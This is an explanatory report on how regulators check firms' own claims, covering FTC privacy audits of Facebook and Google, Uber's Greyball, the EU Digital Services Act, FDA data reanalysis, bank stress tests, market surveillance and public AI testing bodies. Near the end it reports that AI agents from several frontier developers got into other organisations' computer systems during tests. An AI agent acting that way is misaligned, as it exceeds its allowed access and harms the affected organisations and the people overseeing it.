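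In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray explains that Facebook and Google, which were under similar orders, both chose a kind of audit called an attestation. Management asserts that it has suitable controls, and the assessor looks for evidence that the assertion is true. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), covering the two years to February 2015, shows that it examined "Management's Assertion" against "Company-specific criteria". Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert she quotes says that an assessor checks that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor testing security tries to set a weak password.

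Facebook's checks on apps show how a company can have a control that achieves little. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which the department filed for the FTC, alleges that Facebook used software to confirm that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but did not check that the policy complied with Facebook's rules. An assessor could truthfully certify that the software worked even if the policies broke those rules.

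### What PwC passed

In 2014 an academic researcher paid about 270,000 Facebook users to take a personality survey through his app, which also collected data on their friends. Between the summer of 2014 and May 2015, he passed data on about 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's rules forbade the transfer. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Facebook confirmed it within days of a *Guardian* article in December 2015 and told the researcher and the firm to delete the data. More than 30 employees, including senior managers, learned of the transfer. Until March 2018, Facebook's reports to investors still described misuse of user data as something that might happen.

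PwC passed Facebook's controls for both of the two-year periods in which the transfers took place. For the second, which ended in February 2017, it concluded that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout (quoted in Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, 2018). The campaign group EPIC obtained a redacted copy of the audit report through freedom-of-information law. According to EPIC (2018), Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of 87 million people worldwide.

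In PwC's defence, "reasonable assurance" does not mean that no outsider will ever break the rules, and the order did not require PwC to hunt for violations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook also did not tell PwC or the FTC that it punished developers who broke its rules more or less severely depending on how much money they brought in. More than two dozen favoured developers kept access to friends' data after Facebook said in 2014 that it would end this access, some until June 2018.

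The FTC had already objected to apps collecting friends' data, so it knew of the danger. But it didn't know what developers did with the data afterwards, and Facebook turned out not to know either, because it had kept no organised record of where the data went. The FTC had delegated the checking to PwC, which Facebook paid and which used criteria that Facebook wrote. PwC was more independent of Facebook than Boeing's delegated engineers were of Boeing, but it probably knew much less about the product.

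Google's assessments worked no better. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC gave Google a clean report in 2012, the year the FTC acted against the company for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The FTC had learned of the bypassing from a newspaper. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the orders, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now.

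### The $5 billion penalty and the second order

The Cambridge Analytica story became a scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former employee, went to the press. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's case and $100 million to settle the SEC's. The FTC's penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Nobody knows how a court would have counted violations, but if it had counted one for each of 30 million affected Americans, at up to $16,000 each, the maximum penalty would have been $480 billion.

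Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. They objected that it left Facebook's business model unchanged and protected its executives from liability. The majority replied that the agency would probably have won less in court.

The new order corrected several of the old one's faults. The assessor has to gather its own facts, and FTC rules bar it from relying mainly on management's assertions. It also meets a committee of independent directors every quarter without managers present, according to the FTC fact sheet. Protiviti replaced PwC as assessor under the new order. Its first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, found that the foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* cites the number and seriousness of the gaps as a risk to the public.

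This suggests that the assessor's instructions matter, but the comparison is imperfect. Protiviti was judging a new and more demanding programme in its first months. PwC had also turned critical by 2019, as The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported, but by then the scandal had made it clear where to look for problems.

In 2023 the FTC responded to these gaps by proposing to stop the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from children's data and to bar it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no serious weaknesses. Meta (2024) replied, in a filing of more than 800 pages, that it had "More Than Satisfied Every Requirement" of the section in dispute. It also sued to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement, and the two sides were still arguing about that in April 2026, according to MLex's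 *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

### Frances Haugen's documents

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal Facebook documents. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's civic integrity team, had copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving that year. No American agency regulated how a feed ranks posts, so her complaints to the SEC argued that Facebook had misled investors.

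Some of the documents differed from what Facebook had told the public. Facebook had reported that about 97% of the hate speech it removed had been found by its software before any user complained. Internally, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be right. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and the company removes 4,000, of which its software found 3,880 first, the published figure is 97%, but 96,000 messages stay up. Facebook answered that the fairest measure is how often people see hate speech, which it put at about five views in every 10,000.

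The documents about Instagram, which Facebook owns, caused the most anger. A 2019 slide read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. That August two senators asked Facebook for its research on the subject, and the company sent a six-page letter without the studies.

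Facebook replied, with some justification, that the press had quoted the research selectively. The one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and the other two-thirds said that Instagram made no difference or helped. For 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Some of the studies were small, and a survey of users' own opinions cannot prove what caused their feelings. These were reasons to publish the research along with its limits, but Facebook released the slides only after the leak.

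Meta did have a better test. In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta ended a 2020 study after finding that people asked to stop using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to a DPA report in TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by a majority of US states, which had accused it of designing addictive features and concealing research on harm. The settlement does not establish that the accusations were true.

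Leaks can also discourage research. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that, after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers had discouraged staff from collecting evidence that children were coming to harm in its virtual-reality products. Meta denied it. If the researchers are right, the leak gave Meta a reason to avoid learning facts that might later be disclosed. Even a regulator with the power to demand every document cannot obtain findings from research that was never done.

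### The dataset that left out half the users

In 2020 Facebook also gave outside academics data on how people had viewed and shared tens of millions of web links, through a project called Social Science One. In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the American data covered only about half of the users it was supposed to cover. Facebook had left out people whose political leanings its software could not identify.

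An omission like this can badly distort a study of political news. Suppose political stories make up 10% of what politically active users see and 2% of what other users see, and the two groups are the same size. The true average is 6%, but a researcher with data on only the first group would report 10%.

Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, and nobody has shown otherwise. Academics had been working with the data for more than a year, but they could not have discovered that users were missing without a second source to compare it with.

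Researchers at New York University collected data on Facebook's political adverts without relying on the company's archive. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, saying that its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users from such collection. An FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement did not bar good-faith research in the public interest.

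### Greyball

Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested, and Uber went further by identifying the inspectors. Uber often launched in cities before it had permission, and officials would order rides to catch its drivers. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had a program called Greyball, which showed selected people a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist or with none available. If one of these people did get a ride, Uber could tell the driver to cancel.

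Uber employees looked for officials by drawing a boundary around government offices and watching for people there who kept opening and closing the app. They also checked whether a user's credit card came from an institution such as a police credit union, and searched social media profiles. Some officials bought cheap phones for the purpose, so employees went to shops to look up those models' identification numbers.

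Uber said it used Greyball against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people who might attack drivers. Those uses are legitimate, and the same software can hide cars from a violent passenger or an inspector. But Uber also listed among the program's targets opponents who worked with officials on what it called secret stings. Within a week of the article, it said it would stop using Greyball against regulators.

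The city of Portland, Oregon, then investigated and found that in December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 accounts there, 16 of which belonged to officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from the city's inspectors. This data gap was unusual because the inspectors had observations, but Uber had fabricated them. Sending more inspectors with their own phones would not have helped for long. Inspectors would have been harder to detect if they had borrowed phones from ordinary customers with years of past rides.

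### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to fill these gaps. It puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Their operators must assess and reduce the risks that their services and algorithms create, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, publish a searchable archive of adverts and give researchers data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

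The audits improve on the 2012 order. They take place every year, and the platform must publish the report and respond in writing to any criticism. A firm that sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year cannot be its auditor. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and where the Act's duties are vague, it can still supply its own benchmarks for compliance, as under the 2012 order.

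The Commission can also get evidence directly from platforms instead of relying on the audits. In January 2025 it ordered X (formerly Twitter) to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and to keep records of any changes it made to the system that year. These records let officials later reconstruct what the system did, even though it changes daily.

Researchers have two routes to platform data, one for public data and one for non-public data. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, defines public data as whatever appears on the platform's public interface, such as the number of likes or comments. The route for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes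 to the request if it does not have the data or if releasing them would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

These are the main decisions on transparency and risk reporting since the start of 2025, with the largest fine for comparison:

| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | TikTok | Archive of adverts | Preliminary finding, then binding commitments in December 2025 |
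| June 2025 | AliExpress | Several duties, including advert transparency and researchers' access | Binding commitments |
| October 2025 | Meta, TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, which both dispute |
| December 2025 | X | Archive of adverts, researchers' access, misleading blue checkmarks | €120 million fine |
| May 2026 | Temu | Inadequate risk assessment | €200 million fine |
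| July 2026 | AliExpress | Illegal and unsafe products | €550 million fine |

In the October 2025 cases, the Commission complained that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). TikTok argued that the Act's access requirements conflict with EU privacy law. The conflict is real, since Cambridge Analytica also got its data through an academic, but vetting by a regulator is a much stronger safeguard than the box Facebook asked app developers to tick. Meta's later commitments, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. Reporting a post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook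 and Instagram moderation*.

The two largest fines went to online marketplaces, where officials can check a company's account against physical goods. It is much easier to prove that a toy is unsafe than that a ranking is harmful. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) confirms that Temu was fined for failing to assess its risks properly. During the investigation, the Commission's mystery shoppers found that customers were very likely to come across unsafe goods such as baby toys. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, calls the July penalty the largest under the Digital Services Act up to then. Fines also depend on a company's turnover and how serious the breach is, so the pattern may partly be chance.

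By early December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics think this is too slow. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. X challenged its fine in court but also submitted a plan for complying with the rules, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

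Companies have gone to court from the start. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando contested their place on the list of very large platforms, lost, and appealed. Amazon also won a ruling that let it delay publishing its archive of adverts, but the Commission got that ruling overturned. The EU General Court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. Meta and TikTok won their cases in September 2025, when the same court annulled the decisions setting the fees they pay for their own supervision. The court found that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to calculate the fees, but left them in place while the Commission corrected this.

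### Staff and money

In 2019 the FTC told Congress that it had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security for the whole American economy. Facebook had 35,587 employees at the end of 2018. The FTC's entire budget that year was about $306 million, about what Facebook took in every two days.

The Commission charges platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. The first annual bill for all platforms was about €45 million, roughly what Meta spent on research and development every half day in 2023. Meta's share was about €11 million. Meta complained that companies that make a loss pay nothing, however much supervision they require, so profitable companies cover their share.

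The Commission gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it opened in Seville in 2023 with a planned staff of about 30. The centre's data scientists and social scientists analyse how ranking systems work and advise the officials who bring cases. The centre is a response to the skill gap, but its small staff covers every very large platform. Comparing that staff with Meta's whole workforce exaggerates the problem, since most of Meta's engineers never deal with a regulator. A fairer comparison would be with the lawyers and engineers a company assigns to one investigation, but companies don't publish that number.

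National regulators also report a lack of resources. In February 2026, the head of Britain's equality regulator told a parliamentary committee examining discrimination by AI systems that her organisation's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the regulators present thought their legal powers were largely adequate. The European Commission's workload is still growing. Peers notes that in August 2026 it added Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services it supervises.

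## Regulators that built their own analysis: drug reviewers, bank stress tests and market surveillance

Some regulators have the staff and data to redo a firm's calculations and reach a different answer. The FDA does this for new medicines, the Federal Reserve does it for large banks, and the SEC has spent more than a decade trying to do it for the stock market.

### Rerunning the company's trial

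A company that applies to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the data on every patient in its main trials. It must also send the complete case report form for each patient who died or dropped out because of a side effect. For trials that began after December 2016, the data must be in a standard electronic format, so reviewers can run the same software on every application.

The agency's statisticians then redo the company's analysis and try others. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 100 take a placebo, and 40 in each group recover. If 20 of the drug patients quit because of side effects before recovering, and the company counts only patients who finished, the recovery rate on the drug rises from 40% to 50%, and a useless drug appears to work. A reviewer with the patient records can recalculate the rate with those 20 patients included.

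The FDA's fuller data led it to a different conclusion about Celebrex, a painkiller that competed with Vioxx, than the one published in a journal. The 2000 article reported that Celebrex caused fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than older painkillers in a trial of about 8,000 patients. It covered only the first six months of a longer trial, but the FDA had all the results. Over the full period, the agency's reviewers found no statistically significant advantage in serious ulcer complications, and the agency kept the standard warning about stomach bleeding on the label. The company argued that the later months were unreliable because patients with early stomach trouble had left the comparison groups. Such departures can distort results, but the protocol had called for an analysis of the whole trial. According to RAPS, researchers have since urged regulators to publish their evaluations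 of trial data through academic outlets, where doctors are more likely to see them.

Even when a regulator has the data and skill to do good analysis, its senior officials can decide against it. Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail, then decided from later data that one of them had succeeded. An FDA statistician disagreed, and in November 2020 the agency's outside advisers voted almost unanimously against the drug. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that some advisers thought the agency's relationship with the company was too collegial. Senior FDA officials approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed a brain protein that might be linked to the disease.

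Patient-level data also contain judgements that a statistician can't check by rerunning the numbers. The evidence for Tavneos, a drug for inflamed blood vessels that the FDA approved in 2021, depends on doctors deciding whether each patient is in remission. Its maker, Amgen, asked a Duke University institute to judge the patients' outcomes again without knowing who had taken which treatment. According to Zamann Pharma's *FDA Weighs Tavneos Withdrawal; Amgen’s Reanalysis Fails to Confirm Week-52 Superiority* (2026), the drug still did no worse than the standard treatment, but it no longer showed an advantage after a year. As with Study 329, the result depended on how individual patients were classified.

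### Who pays the reviewers

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug review. In the early 1990s patients waited a long time for the agency to review new drugs, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and about $399 million from Congress on drug review that year, so companies paid 77%. In Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025), a former official said that fees cover 83% of the payroll at the agency's drug centre.

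Every five years the FDA negotiates its user fees, review deadlines and hiring goals with the industry. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that having to account for its spending to the companies it reviews weakens the agency and gives the industry leverage. AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* points out some protections: the FDA chooses its own staff, does not hire them to review particular applications, and promises a timely answer rather than a favourable one. The fees also go into a common pool, and 80% of the target revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already approved.

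Companies that pay do not always get approval. According to preliminary figures, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in the 2024 financial year won FDA approval at the first attempt. These rates don't show whether reviewers gave companies the benefit of the doubt in close cases. The deadlines may matter more than the money. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the data.

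The law lets the FDA collect the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review, a condition meant to stop Congress from replacing its own funding with fees. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $111 million more than that. A 28% cut in the agency's public spending on drug review would have put nearly $1.5 billion of fees at risk.

### The 2009 bank stress test

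In early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks would survive a deeper recession. The 19 largest all had more capital than the law required at the end of 2008, so the official ratios did not help investors tell them apart. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes how supervisors tested all 19 at once against the same two economic scenarios, one based on the consensus forecast and one worse.

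Each bank estimated its own losses and income for 2009 and 2010. Supervisors gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, such as 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages and 18% to 20% for credit cards in the worse scenario. A bank could use a lower figure only if it had evidence to support it. Supervisors collected details such as when the bank had made its loans and where the borrowers lived. They compared the bank's estimates with their own benchmarks and changed the estimates where they disagreed.

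The main requirement was that a bank should end 2010 with common equity, the part of its capital that absorbs losses first, of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $500 billion of such assets would need $20 billion. If it started with $25 billion of common equity, then lost $40 billion and earned $28 billion in the worse scenario, it would end with $13 billion and have to raise $7 billion.

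Supervisors estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion, and that their loan losses would reach 9.1% over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks were short of capital, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, other deals and higher income than expected had already covered $110 billion of that, which left $75 billion to raise. Nine of the ten had raised enough by November, and the other, the car lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury.

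Supervisors normally keep bank examinations confidential, but this time they published the result for each bank. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called the exercise one of the turning points of the crisis and credited it with giving investors believable information about future losses. Economists at the New York Fed tested this idea using share prices. They found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that the shares of banks with bigger shortfalls than expected did worse.

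Besides the information, the Treasury's promise of capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately probably helped calm investors. The scenario was milder than supervisors intended. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% assumed in the "more adverse" path, although 2010 turned out better than the scenario.

### The Federal Reserve's own models

In 2009 supervisors had to start from the banks' own estimates because they had no time to produce independent ones. The studies of banks' default estimates show that this was a weak starting point. The Federal Reserve then built its own models. By 2013, according to Bernanke, it had more than 40 and was collecting records on over 350 million consumer loans and 200,000 commercial ones. Federal Reserve staff who did not work on the stress tests checked the models, and a panel of outside experts advised on them.

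The Federal Reserve could also compare 18 banks' estimates for the same kind of loan and question any bank that stood out. The large banks had to submit plans for dividends and share buybacks, and the Federal Reserve could object. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan. Since 2020 it has used the stress test results directly to set part of each bank's capital requirement.

The Federal Reserve kept the full details of its stress-test models secret. CBS News' *Fed chief Bernanke* reported that the Fed compared this to a teacher not giving students the exam questions in advance. Suppose the model projects losses of 9% on one kind of property loan and 6% on another that is equally risky. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the first kind to the second and cut its projected losses by $300 million without becoming safer. Volkswagen exploited a published test in much the same way. Bernanke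 also worried that banks would copy the official models and all share the same blind spots.

Bankers called the Federal Reserve's stress test models a "black box". Their complaint was fair, because a formula they could not see set how much capital they had to hold, and the requirement could change from year to year for reasons they could not check. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Federal Reserve. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model and to take public comments on the models and scenarios each year. Orrick (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve said it was doing so to avoid litigation.

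Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, describes concern that banks could use the details to "game the result". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that the tests had been opaque and volatile, with no meaningful way to appeal. Publication would also let outsiders find mistakes. Both sides are partly right, and a regulator can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing how a model works but changing the scenarios every year. The Fed's proposal goes further and would also put the scenarios out for comment months before each test, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Proposal to Enhance the Transparency*.

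The Federal Reserve mostly kept the previous year's models for 2026 while it reviewed the comments, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The revised rules followed that September.

### The flash crash and the audit trail

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few moments earlier. The SEC and the CFTC took nearly five months to publish an explanation. No single record showed the orders on every exchange and who had placed them, so officials had to collect data from exchanges and trading firms and piece the events together.

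Their report blamed a combination of volatile markets and one large order. A fund manager had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a program like this one increases its sales from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400, even if there are no more real buyers than before.

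That explanation was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but the official report did not mention him. The case against him depended a good deal on a tip from another trader.

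The SEC's quickest improvement was to buy data. In 2013 it began using MIDAS, a system built by a high-speed trading firm. MIDAS collects about a billion records a day from the feeds that exchanges sell to professional traders, and it shows what happened on each exchange to a fraction of a second. But the feeds do not name traders, so the system could not have identified Sarao.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, cancellation and trade in American shares and options, linked to the customer. The first contractor lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the 2010 flash crash. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) reported that the system costs about $250 million a year, equal to roughly an eighth of the SEC's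 budget.

The dispute over who pays has put the database at risk. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, and a brokers' association sued over a plan that let exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan, partly because the SEC had relied on outdated analysis (Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*), but left the database in place (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The SEC then moved to cut the database's running costs and approved a two-year arrangement that splits the database cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Citadel and the brokers' association went back to the same court to challenge a later SEC order, and *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae* (Berry and Coleman, May 2026) supported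 them.

The database also raises a privacy objection, because it records the trades of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Officials can still ask a broker for the name behind a suspicious account, but this adds a step.

### Swap data after 2008

AIG and Lehman had shown how little officials knew about swaps, even though just 20 or 30 dealers accounted for almost the entire market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms to report every swap to a central database called a swap data repository.

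Firms began reporting swaps at the end of 2012, and the data were at first nearly useless. Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said in March 2013 that the agency's staff could not find even the London Whale's trades in the files. The CFTC had told firms which facts to report but had not set a format, so firms described the same kind of trade in different ways. Two banks might enter $50 million swaps as "50,000,000" and "50" (in millions), and a computer adding them would get about half the true total. The CFTC adopted standard fields in 2020, and firms had to use them from December 2022.

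The SEC oversees swaps on a single company or security, including credit default swaps of the kind that ruined AIG. It did not start collecting reports on these swaps until November 2021, 11 years after it gained the legal right to the data, because officials first had to write rules, agree on formats and build systems.

Regulators also had no regular data on repos, the kind of short-term loan Lehman had disguised, when two financial firms dealt directly with each other instead of through a clearing house. The Office of Financial Research, which Congress created in 2010 to collect data on financial risks, began gathering data on these deals in late 2024. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of repos, and the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* states that the new collection added more than $5 trillion.

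### Whether capacity makes a difference

The effect of better supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest firms. To get around this, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used the fact that each regional Federal Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest banks in its district. A bank that ranks among the top few in one district may therefore get more supervision than an equally large bank that ranks lower in another. Among similar banks, they found that those with more supervision made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study could not rule out every other difference between the banks, but it is some of the best evidence that the time supervisors spend on a bank reduces its risk.

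Evidence on budgets supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe (2009) found that countries whose securities regulators had more staff and money tended to have more developed stock markets. A country with a large stock market can also afford a large regulator, so the causation may run the other way. Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal (2011) found that US firms near SEC offices, which the SEC investigates more often, were less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

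Skilled staff often leave for the firms they regulate, and the prospect of such a job might tempt them to be lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers across 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases impresses employers. The results suggested leniency only among some lawyers who went to firms that defend clients against the SEC, and some in the Washington office. A regulator that banned such moves might therefore lose some of its best people. The study covers only lawyers in court cases, and a bank examiner's leniency would be harder to see.

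### What wears these systems down

The three systems have depended on the same four things, though market surveillance has had the least of each.

| | Drug review | Bank stress tests | Market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to raw data | Records of every patient in the main trials | Loan-by-loan records from large banks | Orders and trades, fully only since the 2020s |
| Staff who can redo the analysis | FDA statisticians and doctors | Federal Reserve economists with their own models | SEC and CFTC analysts, with data that were long unusable |
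| Power if a firm stalls | Refuse approval, so the firm earns nothing | Raise the capital requirement, which limits dividends | Bring a case, which can take years |
| Money | Mostly company fees, renewed every five years | The Federal Reserve's own income | Exchanges and brokers, who dispute their shares in court |

Officials can cut an agency even when it has a steady source of money. Large financial firms pay for the Office of Financial Research, so cutting it saves taxpayers nothing. It employed the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in the 2025 financial year and plans for 72 in 2026, and its budget is due to fall from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62 million in 2027. Republicans in Congress tried to abolish it as a duplicate of other agencies, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the 2025 budget law. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial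 crisis* (2026) reported in March that only a few people remained on its data team. The office says it met its performance targets in 2025 and that artificial intelligence has made its staff more efficient. That may be true of its routine work, but its most useful recent achievement was a new data collection, which takes specialists several years to design.

The FDA's drug centre also shrank while its fee income grew. According to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data*, it started the 2025 financial year with 6,044 employees, lost 1,219, hired 126 and had 4,888 by the end of December 2025. Unspent fees rose over the financial year from $297 million to $414 million. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency, cites minutes in which FDA officials told the industry they had spent some of the fees on severance and unused leave, and he asked Congress's auditors to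 decide whether that was lawful (Pallone, 2026).

So far the agency has mostly kept to its deadlines. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* describes an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their commitments. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but deadlines measure only speed. If overworked statisticians had stopped trying alternative analyses, the agency would still have met its deadlines, and the effects on patients would only appear years later.

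In 2025 the FDA laid off most of the officials who negotiate user fees, then rehired them. BioSpace's *FDA's User Fee Negotiation Teams Gutted by Layoffs* reports fears that this would strengthen the companies' bargaining position, and one observer's reply that many people inside the agency would check any deal. The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA and the companies finished technical talks on its replacement in May 2026. Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner and the acting head of its drug centre were forced out that same month.

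## Frontier AI developers and the bodies that test them, 2025–2026

The FDA and the Federal Reserve took decades to acquire the staff, data and legal powers they use to check firms' work. The public bodies that test advanced AI are only a few years old, and each is short of at least one of these. They deal with frontier AI developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

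In the summer and autumn of 2026, several of these companies admitted that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by browsing websites and running programs. The admissions showed outsiders in unusual detail what the companies had known and when.

### Two institutes without powers and an office with them

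Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, with the developers' consent. So does the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which gives the office a legal right to information.

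| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million to $90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Small, with no permanent head | About 140 planned in 2024, for all its duties |
| Access | Unreleased models, by agreement | Unreleased models, by agreement | Documents and answers on demand |
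| Power over developers | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and removal from the EU market |

The British figure comes from two comparisons. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the loan to the American budget, for a total of $15 million for the year, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that.

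The companies are far richer than the bodies that test them. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts the maximum EU fine for OpenAI at a little under €400 million on the company's 2025 figures, which implies a turnover of about €13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI took in as much as the American centre's annual budget about every six hours.

The American centre has skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but it has little influence. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little effect on the decision. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and officials have since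 asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, but it carries little risk for OpenAI because the centre cannot block a release.

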